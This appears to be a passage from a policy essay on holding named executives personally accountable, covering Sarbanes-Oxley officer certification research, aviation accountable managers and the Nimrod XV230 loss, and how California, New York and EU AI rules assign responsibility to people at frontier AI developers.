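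When those conditions are missing, people who know what the audience thinks tend to adopt its view, and people who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right. Suppose Mehta has told the board that the new system will be ready on time. Asking him to justify this may only produce a better defence of the date. He would probably think harder if he knew from the start that someone would question him about the tests.

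The SM&CR meets some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Senior managers know before they take the job that they may have to explain themselves, and regulators applying the "reasonable steps" test examine how they went about the job. It is less certain that the regulators are well informed. Hickman and Brener's interviewees thought the PRA was consistently engaged, but complained that the FCA had too few staff, too little expertise and rapid turnover.

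The experiments also suggest a drawback to giving managers the extra guidance they request about reasonable steps. A detailed list would tell them what the regulator wants to see, and people who know what is wanted tend to supply it. Some vagueness may therefore make managers think harder. It may equally lead them to seek legal advice, which participants in an experiment cannot do.

Accountability can also lead people to use too much information. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, participants predicted students' grades from both relevant and irrelevant facts. Those who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to the irrelevant facts. Bank executives who want to look thorough may run a similar risk by commissioning very long papers, such as the 972-page memo on TSB's migration.

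Researchers have also compared holding people accountable for how they decide with holding them accountable for the result. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) had students choose a product to back and then, when it did badly, decide how much more to spend on it. Students who expected the experimenters to judge their decision process put less money into the failing product. This favours a reasonable-steps test over strict liability, under which a manager in trouble might gamble on a recovery.

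Later work complicates that conclusion. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for their methods were better at sharing knowledge that helped others. People held accountable for both made more accurate forecasts than those held accountable for methods alone.

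Bank executives who run lending or computer systems can learn less from being held accountable for results than forecasters in a tournament can, because they see so few results while still in the job. The forecasters soon find out whether they were right, and then try again. A lending executive may wait years to find out whether a loan was sound, and a bank may replace its main computer system once in a decade.

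## Did officer certification improve company accounts?

Most of the evidence on British senior managers comes from asking them, but researchers who study officer certification in the United States can use share prices and published accounts. Several studies found that managers manipulated accounting entries less in the first years after 2002. Researchers disagree about whether the improvement lasted and whether managers found other ways to flatter their results. Nobody has established how much of the change came from requiring officers to certify the accounts.

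### The sworn statements of summer 2002

On 27 June 2002, a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 listed companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. The order covered companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion, about 690 of which had to respond by 14 August. From 29 July the SEC published a daily list of companies that had certified, and the press tracked the number.

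More than nine in ten companies met the August deadline for certifying their accounts. The rest were already bankrupt or had well-publicised accounting problems, according to *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006). Anyone who checked the list on 15 August would therefore have learned little new.

The order gave researchers a chance to test whether investors valued the oath. They used event studies, which compare a share's actual return on a given day with the return that its past behaviour would predict:

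**Abnormal return = actual return − expected return**

Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day its officers certify, the market rises 0.5%, so the shares should rise 0.6%. If they rise 1.1%, the abnormal return is 0.5%. Researchers average this figure across many companies and test whether the average is larger than chance would produce.

An event study can miss an effect if investors guessed the news beforehand, because the price has already moved. It can also find a false effect if many companies share an event date and other news that day moves their prices. On 8 August, for example, the International Monetary Fund announced a rescue package for Brazil, which affected two large banks that certified the same day. A researcher who treated the two banks' price moves as independent evidence about certification would be overconfident.

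### Did investors care?

In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002) studied the 688 companies they counted as facing the August deadline. They found no significant abnormal return for companies that certified or for those that did not, and called certification a "non-event". Haslem said this was because the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Yeager 2007, *FSU researcher*).

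Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied 40 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), all of which certified on time. Their average abnormal return on the day they certified was 0.2% to 0.3%, which could have been chance. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained more than 2%, and the banks that had not yet certified also rose that day. Hirtle reasoned that investors saw two banks certify and guessed that the others would follow. When she added each bank's return on 31 July to its return on its own certification day, the average gain was between 0.85% and 1%.

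She found no such gains at the next 25 largest bank holding companies, which the order did not cover, so general good news about banks is a less likely explanation. However, the result depends on counting the reaction on 31 July for every bank, which she did after finding little reaction on most banks' own certification days.

Hirtle also found larger gains at opaque banks, which outsiders find hard to assess. Banks with more bad loans gained more, as did banks with more business and commercial property loans, which are hard for outsiders to value. If two rating agencies disagreed about a bank's debt by one notch, its gain was about 0.7% larger. Other measures of opacity, such as how much analysts disagreed about the bank's profits, did not predict the gain.

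Analysts' profit forecasts for the 40 banks moved closer together over the following year or so, compared with forecasts for the 25 smaller ones. Hirtle took this as preliminary evidence of a lasting benefit. But Sarbanes-Oxley extended certification to all listed companies at the end of August 2002, so officers at both groups of banks were signing during that year, which makes the difference between the groups weak evidence about what signing does.

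Griffin and Lont (2003) measured how far share prices moved in either direction. They expected investors to disagree about whether certification was good for a company, so gains and losses would cancel out in an average. They compared 645 companies' price moves in 2002 with the same companies' moves around filings in earlier years.

Share prices moved more than usual around the SEC's order in June, the passage of Sarbanes-Oxley in July, and the SEC's proposal on 2 August to extend certification to all companies. They also moved more around filings on 14 August, but not around filings on other days. Market-adjusted moves on 14 August were 72.5% larger than in 1995–2001. Griffin and Lont attributed this to uncertainty about what certification would cost and involve. Griffin warned the SEC that lasting uncertainty could make it more expensive for companies to raise money.

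Some of these dates coincided with other news. Congress passed the Act only days after WorldCom went bankrupt, so investors had other reasons to be nervous that week. A large price move also doesn't show what investors were reacting to. They might have expected better accounts, or just bigger legal bills.

In *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006) disagree more directly with the "non-event" finding. They report positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies that certified by 14 August. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for the shares also narrowed. Dealers widen this gap when they fear trading with people who know more than they do, so a narrower gap suggests they felt better informed. The gains were larger at companies that were under investigation, recorded revenue aggressively, or used Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

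A later study, *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation* (Bai, Hu and Hsiao, 2022), also found positive returns, in a sample of 833 companies, but it adds little. Bai, Hu and Hsiao scaled the returns so that the standard deviation should have been about 1 if certification had no effect. They report 572, so the scaling seems to be wrong. Their significance test also treats the companies as independent, although most certified within the same two weeks.

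Differences in sample and method explain part of the conflict. If 40 opaque banks gained 1% and the other 648 companies gained nothing, the average gain across all 688 would be about 0.06%, which is far too small to detect. Hirtle and Bhattacharya's team could therefore both be right. Griffin and Lont's result is also compatible with an average return of zero, because it concerns the size of returns rather than their direction. When they repeated the tests of direction, average returns were positive on 8 and 14 August but negative on 12 and 13 August. Certification is unlikely to have changed from good news to bad and back within a week, so the pattern looks more like the effect of other events on those days.

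The disagreement between Chang's team and Bhattacharya's is harder to resolve, because both studied the direction of returns after the same order. Most plausibly, the oath reassured investors about companies they already distrusted and gave them little information about the rest.

Even a clear gain in share prices would not prove that accounts had improved, because the officers were mostly swearing to reports that their companies had already published. The order could show whether executives were willing to vouch for those reports, but researchers had to examine later accounts to learn whether certification changed how companies prepared them.

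### Two ways to reach a profit target

Suppose analysts expect a pump manufacturer to make a profit of $10 million this quarter, and it is heading for $9.4 million. Its finance chief could close the gap in either of these ways (all figures in millions of dollars):

| | No manipulation | Change an estimate | Postpone maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before the two costs below | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
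| Expected loss from customers who will not pay | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Factory maintenance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Reported profit | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In the middle column, the finance chief predicts that more customers will pay their bills. This changes neither the company's cash nor its operations. It is called accrual manipulation, after accruals, the accounting entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash. The effect on profit usually reverses later. If the customers don't pay, the missing $0.6 million will reduce a later quarter's profit.

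In the last column, the company actually spends less on maintenance. Accountants call this real earnings management. The accounts are accurate, but a neglected machine may break down and cost more than the company saved.

A company can also raise its reported profit by overproducing. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $6 million a quarter and sells 1,000 pumps. If it makes 1,000, each pump is assigned $6,000 of fixed cost. If it makes 1,200, each is assigned only $5,000, so the reported cost of the 1,000 it sells falls by $1 million. The other $1 million is recorded as part of the value of the 200 unsold pumps.

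Officers who certify accounts that use the method in the middle column risk making a false statement if they do not believe the estimate. They can usually honestly certify accounts that use the method in the last column, because those accounts are accurate. If certification deterred managers from using the first method, some might switch to the second.

In a survey by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, 80% of finance executives said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet a profit target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value. Their paper *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* concludes that companies destroyed more value by legally chasing targets than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the time.

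### What happened to the accounts

One sign of manipulation is that companies exactly meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts more often than they narrowly miss them, since honest results should fall just short about as often. Koh, Matsumoto and Rajgopal, in *Meeting or Beating Analyst Expectations in the Post-Scandals World*, found that companies met or narrowly beat forecasts less often after the scandals. Managers relied less on accruals that increased profit. Investors also stopped paying a premium for shares in companies that only just met the forecast, so managers had less to gain from doing so.

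But managers were also giving analysts more guidance about what profits to expect. A finance chief who persuades analysts to lower their forecast from $10 million to $9.4 million can then meet the forecast without manipulating the accounts. This is more honest than inventing a profit, but it may not leave investors much better informed.

The most influential study is Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*. It covers 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005. Cohen, Dey and Lys could not observe manipulation directly, so they estimated it:

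**Discretionary accruals = total accruals − normal accruals**

Total accruals are a company's profit minus the cash from its operations. Normal accruals are what a statistical model predicts from the company's sales growth, property and equipment, based on other companies in the same industry and year. If a company reports a profit of $10 million but its operations brought in $7 million in cash, its total accruals are $3 million. If the model predicts $2 million, the remaining $1 million counts as discretionary. They estimated real earnings management in a similar way, by looking for unusually high production costs, unusually low spending on things like research and advertising, and unusual cash flows.

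Accrual manipulation rose from 1987, peaked in 2000 and 2001, and fell after the Act. Most of the fall was in entries that increased profit. Real earnings management had long been declining but rose after the Act. Cohen and colleagues found the same change among companies with an obvious motive, those that had narrowly avoided a loss, beaten the previous year's profit or met analysts' forecasts. They concluded that managers had switched to methods that were harder to detect.

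Discretionary accruals are an imperfect measure of manipulation. Cohen and colleagues examined the accounts of 12 companies with extreme values and found that more than half had taken large write-downs or restructuring charges. The others had merged or grown quickly. These are ordinary business events, although a manager can manipulate the figures attached to them. But the measure does detect some fraud, since all but one of the companies in the accounting scandals scored very high on it.

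The timing also complicates the idea of a switch. Real earnings management was already above its trend in 2000 and 2001, before any officer had signed the new certification. Fear of signing therefore cannot explain that early rise, though it may explain the later one.

Later studies have weakened the conclusion further. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, tried to replicate the study and supported many of its conclusions. But the two trends depended partly on how they designed the tests, and they found less substitution between the two methods after the Act. They warned against assuming that a manager who gives up one method will take up the other.

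*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* uses data from 1996 to 2018 and contradicts the idea that companies switched from accrual manipulation to real earnings management. After allowing for other influences, it finds that both fell soon after the reforms. Real earnings management stayed lower, but accrual manipulation eventually returned to its old level. By contrast, *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* finds that real earnings management increased, that it reduced companies' value, and that investors were slow to notice.

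The short-term fall in accrual manipulation is the best-supported result, since studies with different samples and methods found it. The claim that managers switched to manipulating earnings through real business decisions is plausible and fits what executives told Graham's team, but the newest long-run evidence is against it. If accrual manipulation did return to its old level, the reforms may have worked mainly while executives still had the scandals and the threat of prison fresh in mind. The SEC's reluctance to bring cases over certification would have given them little reason to stay afraid.

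### Chief executives who lost their jobs

The Act may have made chief executives more accountable to their own boards. Companies that had to restate their profits were much more likely to replace the chief executive after the Act than before it, according to *How Sarbanes-Oxley Changed Firms’ Responses to Announcements of Earnings Restatements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), the researchers' summary of their own work. They describe this as an informal consequence of the law, because boards acted without a successful prosecution.

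*The certification effect of new legislation*, by Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, compared companies on either side of a threshold that exempted some of them from part of the Act. Companies just above and just below it should be similar in other ways, so this is a stronger test than comparing the years before and after 2002. The increase in dismissals came from the exempt companies. The "certification effect" of the title is the idea that a company that must meet the full set of rules looks respectable to outsiders, so its board feels less pressure to dismiss anyone after a restatement. The term does not refer to officers' signatures.

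Chief executives on both sides of the threshold had to sign, so the signature cannot explain the difference between them. Pozner and colleagues did not find the same effect for finance chiefs, who are more directly involved in preparing accounts but whose departures attract less attention. If boards had mainly been punishing the people at fault, finance chiefs should have been at least as likely to be dismissed. Some boards may have dismissed the chief executive because investors would notice, whether or not that person had caused the error.

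### Did companies take fewer risks?

Critics of the Act feared that executives facing more liability would avoid risky but worthwhile investments. *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared US companies with foreign ones. After the Act, the US companies cut their investment relative to the foreign ones, held more cash and had steadier share prices. The paper suggested several possible causes in the Act, including officers' liability, more independent directors and the rules on internal controls.

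Albuquerque and Zhu (2019) challenged part of this explanation in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Risk-Taking?* They compared US companies that had to follow the Act's rules on internal controls with smaller ones that did not yet have to, and found no evidence that the rules had discouraged investment. Comparing companies within the United States avoids a weakness of the international comparison, in which the effects of other events specific to the country, such as the aftermath of its technology boom, could look like effects of the law. But it cannot measure the effect of certification, because certification applied to both groups.

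An officer who signs vouches that the accounts describe a risky factory accurately, not that the factory will succeed, so it is not obvious why certification would make a chief executive reject it. Certification might still discourage ventures that are hard to value, because their accounts are easier to get wrong. Lower investment would not necessarily be a loss, since some of the spending before 2002 was wasteful.

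### Why the signature is hard to isolate

Certification arrived with many other changes. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a body to inspect auditors, restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to their clients, strengthened boards' audit committees and introduced the yearly checks on internal controls. Arthur Andersen's collapse frightened other auditors, and investors and journalists read accounts more suspiciously. *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior* (Wilson, 2006) lists executives' legal liability, more independent auditors and greater public awareness as reasons why manipulating accruals became less attractive, and each would produce the same fall in the figures.

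Cohen and colleagues found that accrual manipulation rose before the Act as executives received more stock options, which reward them for raising the share price. Once they allowed for executives' pay, manipulation in 2000 and 2001 was no longer unusually high. They did not credit the Act alone for the later decline, noting that investors, auditors and regulators had also become more vigilant.

The ideal experiment would require officers at some companies to certify their accounts and exempt similar companies for several years. The 2002 order came close, because it applied to a company with revenue of $1.3 billion but not to one with $1.1 billion. But the Act extended certification to the smaller company within weeks, which was long enough to compare share prices but much too short to find out whether the larger company began to prepare its accounts more honestly.

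*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) finds that companies whose officers chose to certify were less likely to inflate their profits. But an honest finance chief is probably more willing to sign than a dishonest one. A signature may therefore have been a sign of honesty without making any company more honest, and it could no longer be such a sign once every company had to provide one.

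The SEC's plan to exempt more companies from the auditor's check on internal controls could eventually help researchers separate the effect of officer certification from that of the check. Officers at the newly exempt companies would still have to certify their reports, so researchers could compare those companies with ones just above the new threshold. If errors and restatements increased only among the newly exempt companies, the auditor's check had probably been preventing some that certification alone would not have prevented.

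## Did accountable managers make flying safer?

Nobody appears to have measured whether requiring an accountable manager prevents aircraft accidents, though investigators have counted accidents for decades. Every approved organisation must have such a manager, so researchers can't compare similar airlines with and without one. Most of the evidence concerns safety management systems, of which the accountable manager is only one part. The closest thing to a before-and-after case is the British armed forces, which named accountable commanders after an aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006.

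### What executives believe about their own companies

The most direct evidence is a small opinion survey summarised in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Study* (2017). The consultancy Baines Simmons asked 35 accountable managers, including chief executives, and 15 safety managers how confident they were in their companies' safety management systems. Confidence averaged 79% among the accountable managers and 61% among the safety managers.

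Baines Simmons suggested that accountable managers get much of their information from managers whose targets favour production, while safety managers see more of daily operations but struggle to describe them convincingly. The survey does not establish which group was right, and a few different answers among 15 people could have moved the average noticeably. The gap is still worrying, because accountable managers need an accurate description of a problem before they can fund a fix.

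Regulators' inspections may miss this kind of gap. The Irish Aviation Authority's *Safety Culture Survey 2010* explains that the Authority's audits concentrated on policies, procedures and records, so it surveyed the whole Irish industry to learn about beliefs and attitudes. *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation* (Key, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a literature review for the FAA, concludes that safety management works only if the organisation has a positive safety culture. If so, two airlines with identical manuals and equally powerful accountable managers could have quite different safety results.

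### The FAA's estimates

When the FAA required large airlines to adopt safety management systems and designate accountable executives, it estimated the benefits. *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) identified 123 accidents over ten years with causes that such a system could have mitigated. An earlier version of the analysis counted 172, so the figure depends a good deal on judgement.

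The FAA expected the rule to produce benefits of $105 million to $242 million and cost $135 million over ten years, after discounting later years. At the low end, the rule would cost more than it saved. The FAA also left out of its cost estimate what airlines would spend fixing the hazards they found.

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), which extended the rule to smaller operators and some manufacturers, used accident data from 2015 to 2019:

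| Type of organisation | Accidents that a system could have mitigated | All accidents in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Charter and commuter operators | 35 | 215 |
| Sightseeing operators | 4 | 33 |
| Aircraft designers and manufacturers | 11 | Not given |

Analysts looked at the causes of individual accidents and judged whether a safety management system could have dealt with them. They concentrated on accidents that killed or seriously injured people, so they may have missed some less serious ones. The FAA's reasoning about benefits amounts to this:

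**Yearly benefit = yearly harm from accidents × share that a system could address × chance that it would succeed**

The FAA could estimate the first two terms but called the last one uncertain, and it did not put a dollar value on the benefits. The benefits depend heavily on that last term. A system with a 10% chance of preventing each of the 35 charter and commuter accidents would have prevented three or four in five years, while one with a 50% chance would have prevented 17 or 18.

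Hindsight also makes it too easy to add accidents to the list, because an analyst who knows why an aircraft crashed can usually name a hazard that the operator should have found. The FAA included a January 2020 helicopter crash that killed nine people in Calabasas, California, among the accidents that a safety management system might have prevented, but the operator already had one. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system lacked a documented policy and evaluations of whether its safety measures worked. That is a fair criticism of the operator, but if analysts count a crash as evidence for safety management systems whether the operator had no system or an inadequate one, no accident can count as evidence against them.

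When a commenter asked the FAA whether any studies showed that these systems affected accident rates, the agency acknowledged a lack of studies documenting a reduction and offered anecdotes from companies that had adopted the systems voluntarily. One company said that executives now heard of new problems sooner, and that managers took formal action within hours on high-risk issues and within 90 days on low-risk ones. An accountable executive is supposed to have this effect. However, companies that volunteer for a safety programme probably care more about safety than the rest, and the FAA did not report how quickly they had acted before adopting the systems.

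### Why falling accident rates do not settle the question

The accident rate of US commercial airlines fell substantially in the ten years before the 2015 rule, so the rule cannot explain that fall, although some airlines were already testing safety management systems voluntarily. Better engines, cockpit warning systems and pilot training also make flying safer, and airlines adopted them over the same decades as the new management rules.

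Accidents are also so rare that chance could hide an improvement. The FAA's 123 accidents amount to about 12 a year. If safety management systems prevented one in five of them, about ten a year would remain. But a count that averages 12 typically varies by three or four from year to year by chance, so a researcher could not detect the improvement in a single year. Even comparing the ten years before the rule with the ten years after it would give a borderline result, and aircraft and training would have changed in the meantime.

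Repair stations in the United States offer a better comparison, because only those that also hold European approval must have a safety management system. Researchers could compare maintenance errors in the two groups before and after the European requirement began. The stations with European approval may be larger and do more international work, so researchers would have to compare how much errors changed within each group. The comparison would still show only the effect of safety management systems, because both groups already had accountable managers.

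### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, finished refuelling in mid-air over southern Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds, the crew received two warnings of fire or smoke. They could not reach the part of the fuselage that was on fire, and it had no automatic extinguisher. They turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

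A fuel leak onto a very hot pipe, not enemy fire, had destroyed the aircraft. The danger dated from the aircraft's original design and later modifications. At the inquest in May 2008, the coroner, Andrew Walker, said that the Nimrod fleet had never been airworthy and should be grounded, but the government kept it flying.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry for the defence secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, he said that the Ministry of Defence had become so complex that it was "difficult to divine who was responsible or accountable for what". Safety committees had multiplied, and power over budgets had moved away from the people who knew the aircraft best.

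The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how this happened. In 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet warned that fewer people were trying to keep ageing aircraft flying as much as before. Notes of a meeting that September described its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry then told its logistics organisation to cut costs by 20% in five years. It also abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and removed a layer of senior officers from the chain that passed down authority over airworthiness.

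Group Captain George Baber, who led the team in charge of the Nimrod, still formally held delegated authority for its airworthiness. His team oversaw a safety case, a document meant to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe. Contractors helped to prepare it, and it missed the danger from the hot pipe. Baber told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed the layer of management above him.

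Haddon-Cave criticised Baber personally, and wrote that pressure to deliver cuts helped to explain his failures but did not excuse them. Haddon-Cave also criticised two former heads of defence logistics, who had much more influence over those cuts. The Nimrod case suggests that naming a responsible person is not enough. The ministry had named one, then given him conflicting priorities and weakened the supervision above him.

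### Duty holders who can stop flying

By December 2009, the government had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, 2009). In April 2010 it created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator independent of the people who fly and maintain military aircraft. It also created a chain of "duty holders", named commanders who answer for risks to life. The head of each service is the senior duty holder. Under them, operating duty holders are responsible for groups of aircraft, and delivery duty holders command individual units.

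According to Atherton's (2014) slides about the new authority, duty holders "bear personal legal responsibility" for safe operation. They must keep risks to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and are expected to stop routine flying if they cannot. A chief air engineer and a senior operator advise them. The letters that pass authority down the chain are meant to make clear that a commander who delegates airworthiness remains responsible for it.

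In about 2012, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* found that duty holders understood the idea of risk to life and appeared to apply it in their work. The panel was less satisfied with the boundaries between duty holders and the organisations that supplied their equipment and support. The regulator was also short of staff.

The armed forces have sometimes grounded aircraft without waiting for a crash. In April 2014 the RAF stopped flying its air cadets' gliders because of doubts about their airworthiness. But a year later, the Military Aviation Authority's *Defence Air Safety Annual Report* still gave only "Limited Assurance" of air safety across defence.

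The latest audit, the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026), grades each organisation's safety arrangements as substantial, moderate, limited or unsatisfactory. Air Command, which runs the RAF, received "moderate", with particular strengths in aviation, while the Army and Navy received "limited". These grades are consistent with duty holders having helped, but they cover much more than flying, and the RAF may have been stronger on safety for other reasons.

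The same audit records that the Military Aviation Authority found serious problems with how some parts of Air Command kept flying safe and checked their own work. The Authority issued a notice that halted all crewed flying at one unit, and others that required improvements at the level of command above. The duty holders should have found and corrected these problems themselves, so the notice counts against them. But it also shows that an independent regulator can step in when a named commander does not act.

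Duty holders also depend on money and people they do not control. Air Command is short of engineers, has ageing buildings and equipment, and relies on other organisations for repairs. The Defence Safety Authority says that long-term underinvestment is limiting how duty holders can manage risk. A commander can ground an aircraft but cannot hire more engineers than the budget allows. Civilian accountable managers are supposed to have the authority to finance safe work, which should put them in a stronger position.

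Some risks still lack a clear owner. The Army struggled to decide who should be the duty holder when soldiers parachuted from foreign aircraft with foreign equipment outside combat. The ministry is now changing how it assigns duty holders, and the Defence Safety Authority warned that the changes could make responsibility less clear. Its concern is reasonable, since reorganisation helped blur responsibility before the Nimrod fire.

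The recent fall in deaths is weak evidence about the effect of duty holders in aviation. The Defence Safety Authority counted nine safety-related deaths across the armed forces in 2022–23 and three the following year, and it confirmed two in 2025–26. These figures include deaths in ground training, and such small numbers can change a lot by chance.

### Does liability at the top silence people below?

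A safety management system depends on people admitting mistakes. In a just culture, staff can report an honest mistake without fear of punishment, but can still be disciplined for recklessness or deliberate violations. Haddon-Cave described a just culture as a balance between a "blame culture" and a "blame-free culture".

Airlines and their staff disagree about which behaviour should be punished. When the FAA was preparing its 2015 rule, unions for pilots and flight attendants, along with Southwest Airlines and a regional airlines' association, worried that companies would use reports to discipline the people who filed them, and wanted a non-punitive system. The FAA required confidential reporting but let airlines punish unacceptable behaviour, such as wilfully disregarding procedures. An employee who is unsure whether a mistake could be punished may decide not to report it.

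Personal liability for executives could make this worse. If Ian Doyle, the mechanic at the invented repair station, blames a loose fitting on a shortage of inspectors, his report could help a prosecutor prove that the accountable manager knew of the danger. The manager can reduce that risk by hiring inspectors, or by discouraging such reports, for example by letting staff know that people who complain about staffing do not get promoted.

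No study appears to have tested whether reporting falls when executives become personally liable. The gap in confidence between accountable managers and safety managers could mean that bad news is not reaching the top, but Baines Simmons blamed production targets, not fear of prosecution. The armed forces provide weak evidence that liability does not reduce reporting. The Navy, whose commanders have personal duties as duty holders, recently recorded a marked improvement in reports of environmental incidents and near misses after introducing a new reporting tool. The commanders' liability did not prevent that improvement, but reporting might have risen further without such liability, and people may report an oil spill more readily than their own mistake.

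The usual reply is that executives and front-line staff have different duties. Doyle must work carefully and report any slips. The accountable manager must make sure that the company learns of slips and deals with their causes. Punishing the manager for ignoring Doyle's report does not require punishing Doyle. A just culture can protect executives too, if regulators excuse an honest misjudgement made after a proper inquiry but not a decision to ignore warnings.

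The Nimrod case supports this reply. People close to the aircraft did speak up in 1998, and more senior people dismissed them. Protecting staff who report a danger achieves little if nobody above them has to act on the report.

The reply works less well for managers in the middle. The head of base maintenance supervises Doyle and answers to the accountable manager, so a report about staffing may look like criticism of both. An accountable manager who fears prosecution may press the maintenance head to keep problems quiet, even while publicly encouraging staff to report them. Courts can add to that fear, as a Greek court did when it convicted the Helios chief executive along with the airline's operations manager and chief engineer.

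Regulators can partly protect reporting by letting staff bypass their managers. Haddon-Cave recommended that military engineers responsible for airworthiness be able to contact the regulator directly. The MAA External Audit Panel found that they could if necessary, but did not say how often anyone had.

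## What AI rules and AI companies already require of named people

California and New York impose duties on frontier AI companies, but neither state's law makes a named executive answerable for them. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required a senior officer's signature, and New York enacted a duty to designate senior staff but repealed it three months later.

| Measure | People the company must identify | Signature | Who pays penalties |
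|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Senior staff responsible for compliance | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | The developer |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | None | None | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act, first version, December 2025 | Senior staff responsible for compliance | None | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act, amended, in force from January 2027 | Contacts for official inquiries | None | The developer |

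### California's lost signature

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to send California's attorney general an annual statement of compliance. The officer who signed it would have had to explain how they had checked that the company complied, including which materials they had reviewed and what testing supported the statement. An officer who had never looked at the test results would therefore have had to disclose that or lie. Sarbanes-Oxley requires less on this point, since a chief executive only has to state that they have reviewed the company's report.

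An early version of the bill treated a false statement as perjury, but legislators replaced that with civil penalties in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. He objected mainly to selecting models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, not to the signature requirement.

A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes as less strict than SB 1047. AGORA's database of AI laws includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from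 their internal use of their models.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its "internal governance practices". The developer could do this by naming a responsible executive or by describing a committee. If the developer breaks its framework, fails to report a serious incident or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a chief scientist approved a safety report that they knew understated a danger, the state could penalise the company under SB 53, but any case against the scientist would have to rely on other law, such as fraud law.

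SB 53's whistleblowing rules do involve officers and directors. A large developer must let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. An executive who has received such a report will find it hard to claim ignorance later, but SB 53 does not make that executive personally responsible for acting on it.

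### New York's eight days

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required each large developer to write a safety protocol that would "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact it to protect employees' privacy, so the public might never have learned the names. The attorney general could demand a fuller copy. The designated staff faced no penalty of their own, while the developer risked up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

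The governor signed this version on 19 December 2025 and its replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The original version was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so the duty to designate someone could have applied for at most eight days.

The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows SB 53 closely and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Each large developer must file a disclosure statement with three contacts, the first of whom is "responsible for receiving inquiries" from officials, a job a junior lawyer could do. The statement must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held developer, so New York will collect the names of more investors than people who manage safety.

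Regulators could still bring back a signature requirement. The Act creates an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting requirements that help safety and transparency. The department already requires a yearly statement from the banks and insurers it supervises about their compliance with its cybersecurity rules, signed by each firm's most senior executive and its head of information security. It might ask AI developers for a similar statement, though a developer could dispute whether the Act allows it.

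### How the European code divides the work

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the British senior managers regime. The code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security sets out four kinds of responsibility for severe risks, and a company that assigns them in the following way is presumed to have done enough:

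| Responsibility | Who should hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages the risks | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run the work that creates them, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | At least one executive who does not run it, such as a chief risk officer |
| Checking that the system works | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

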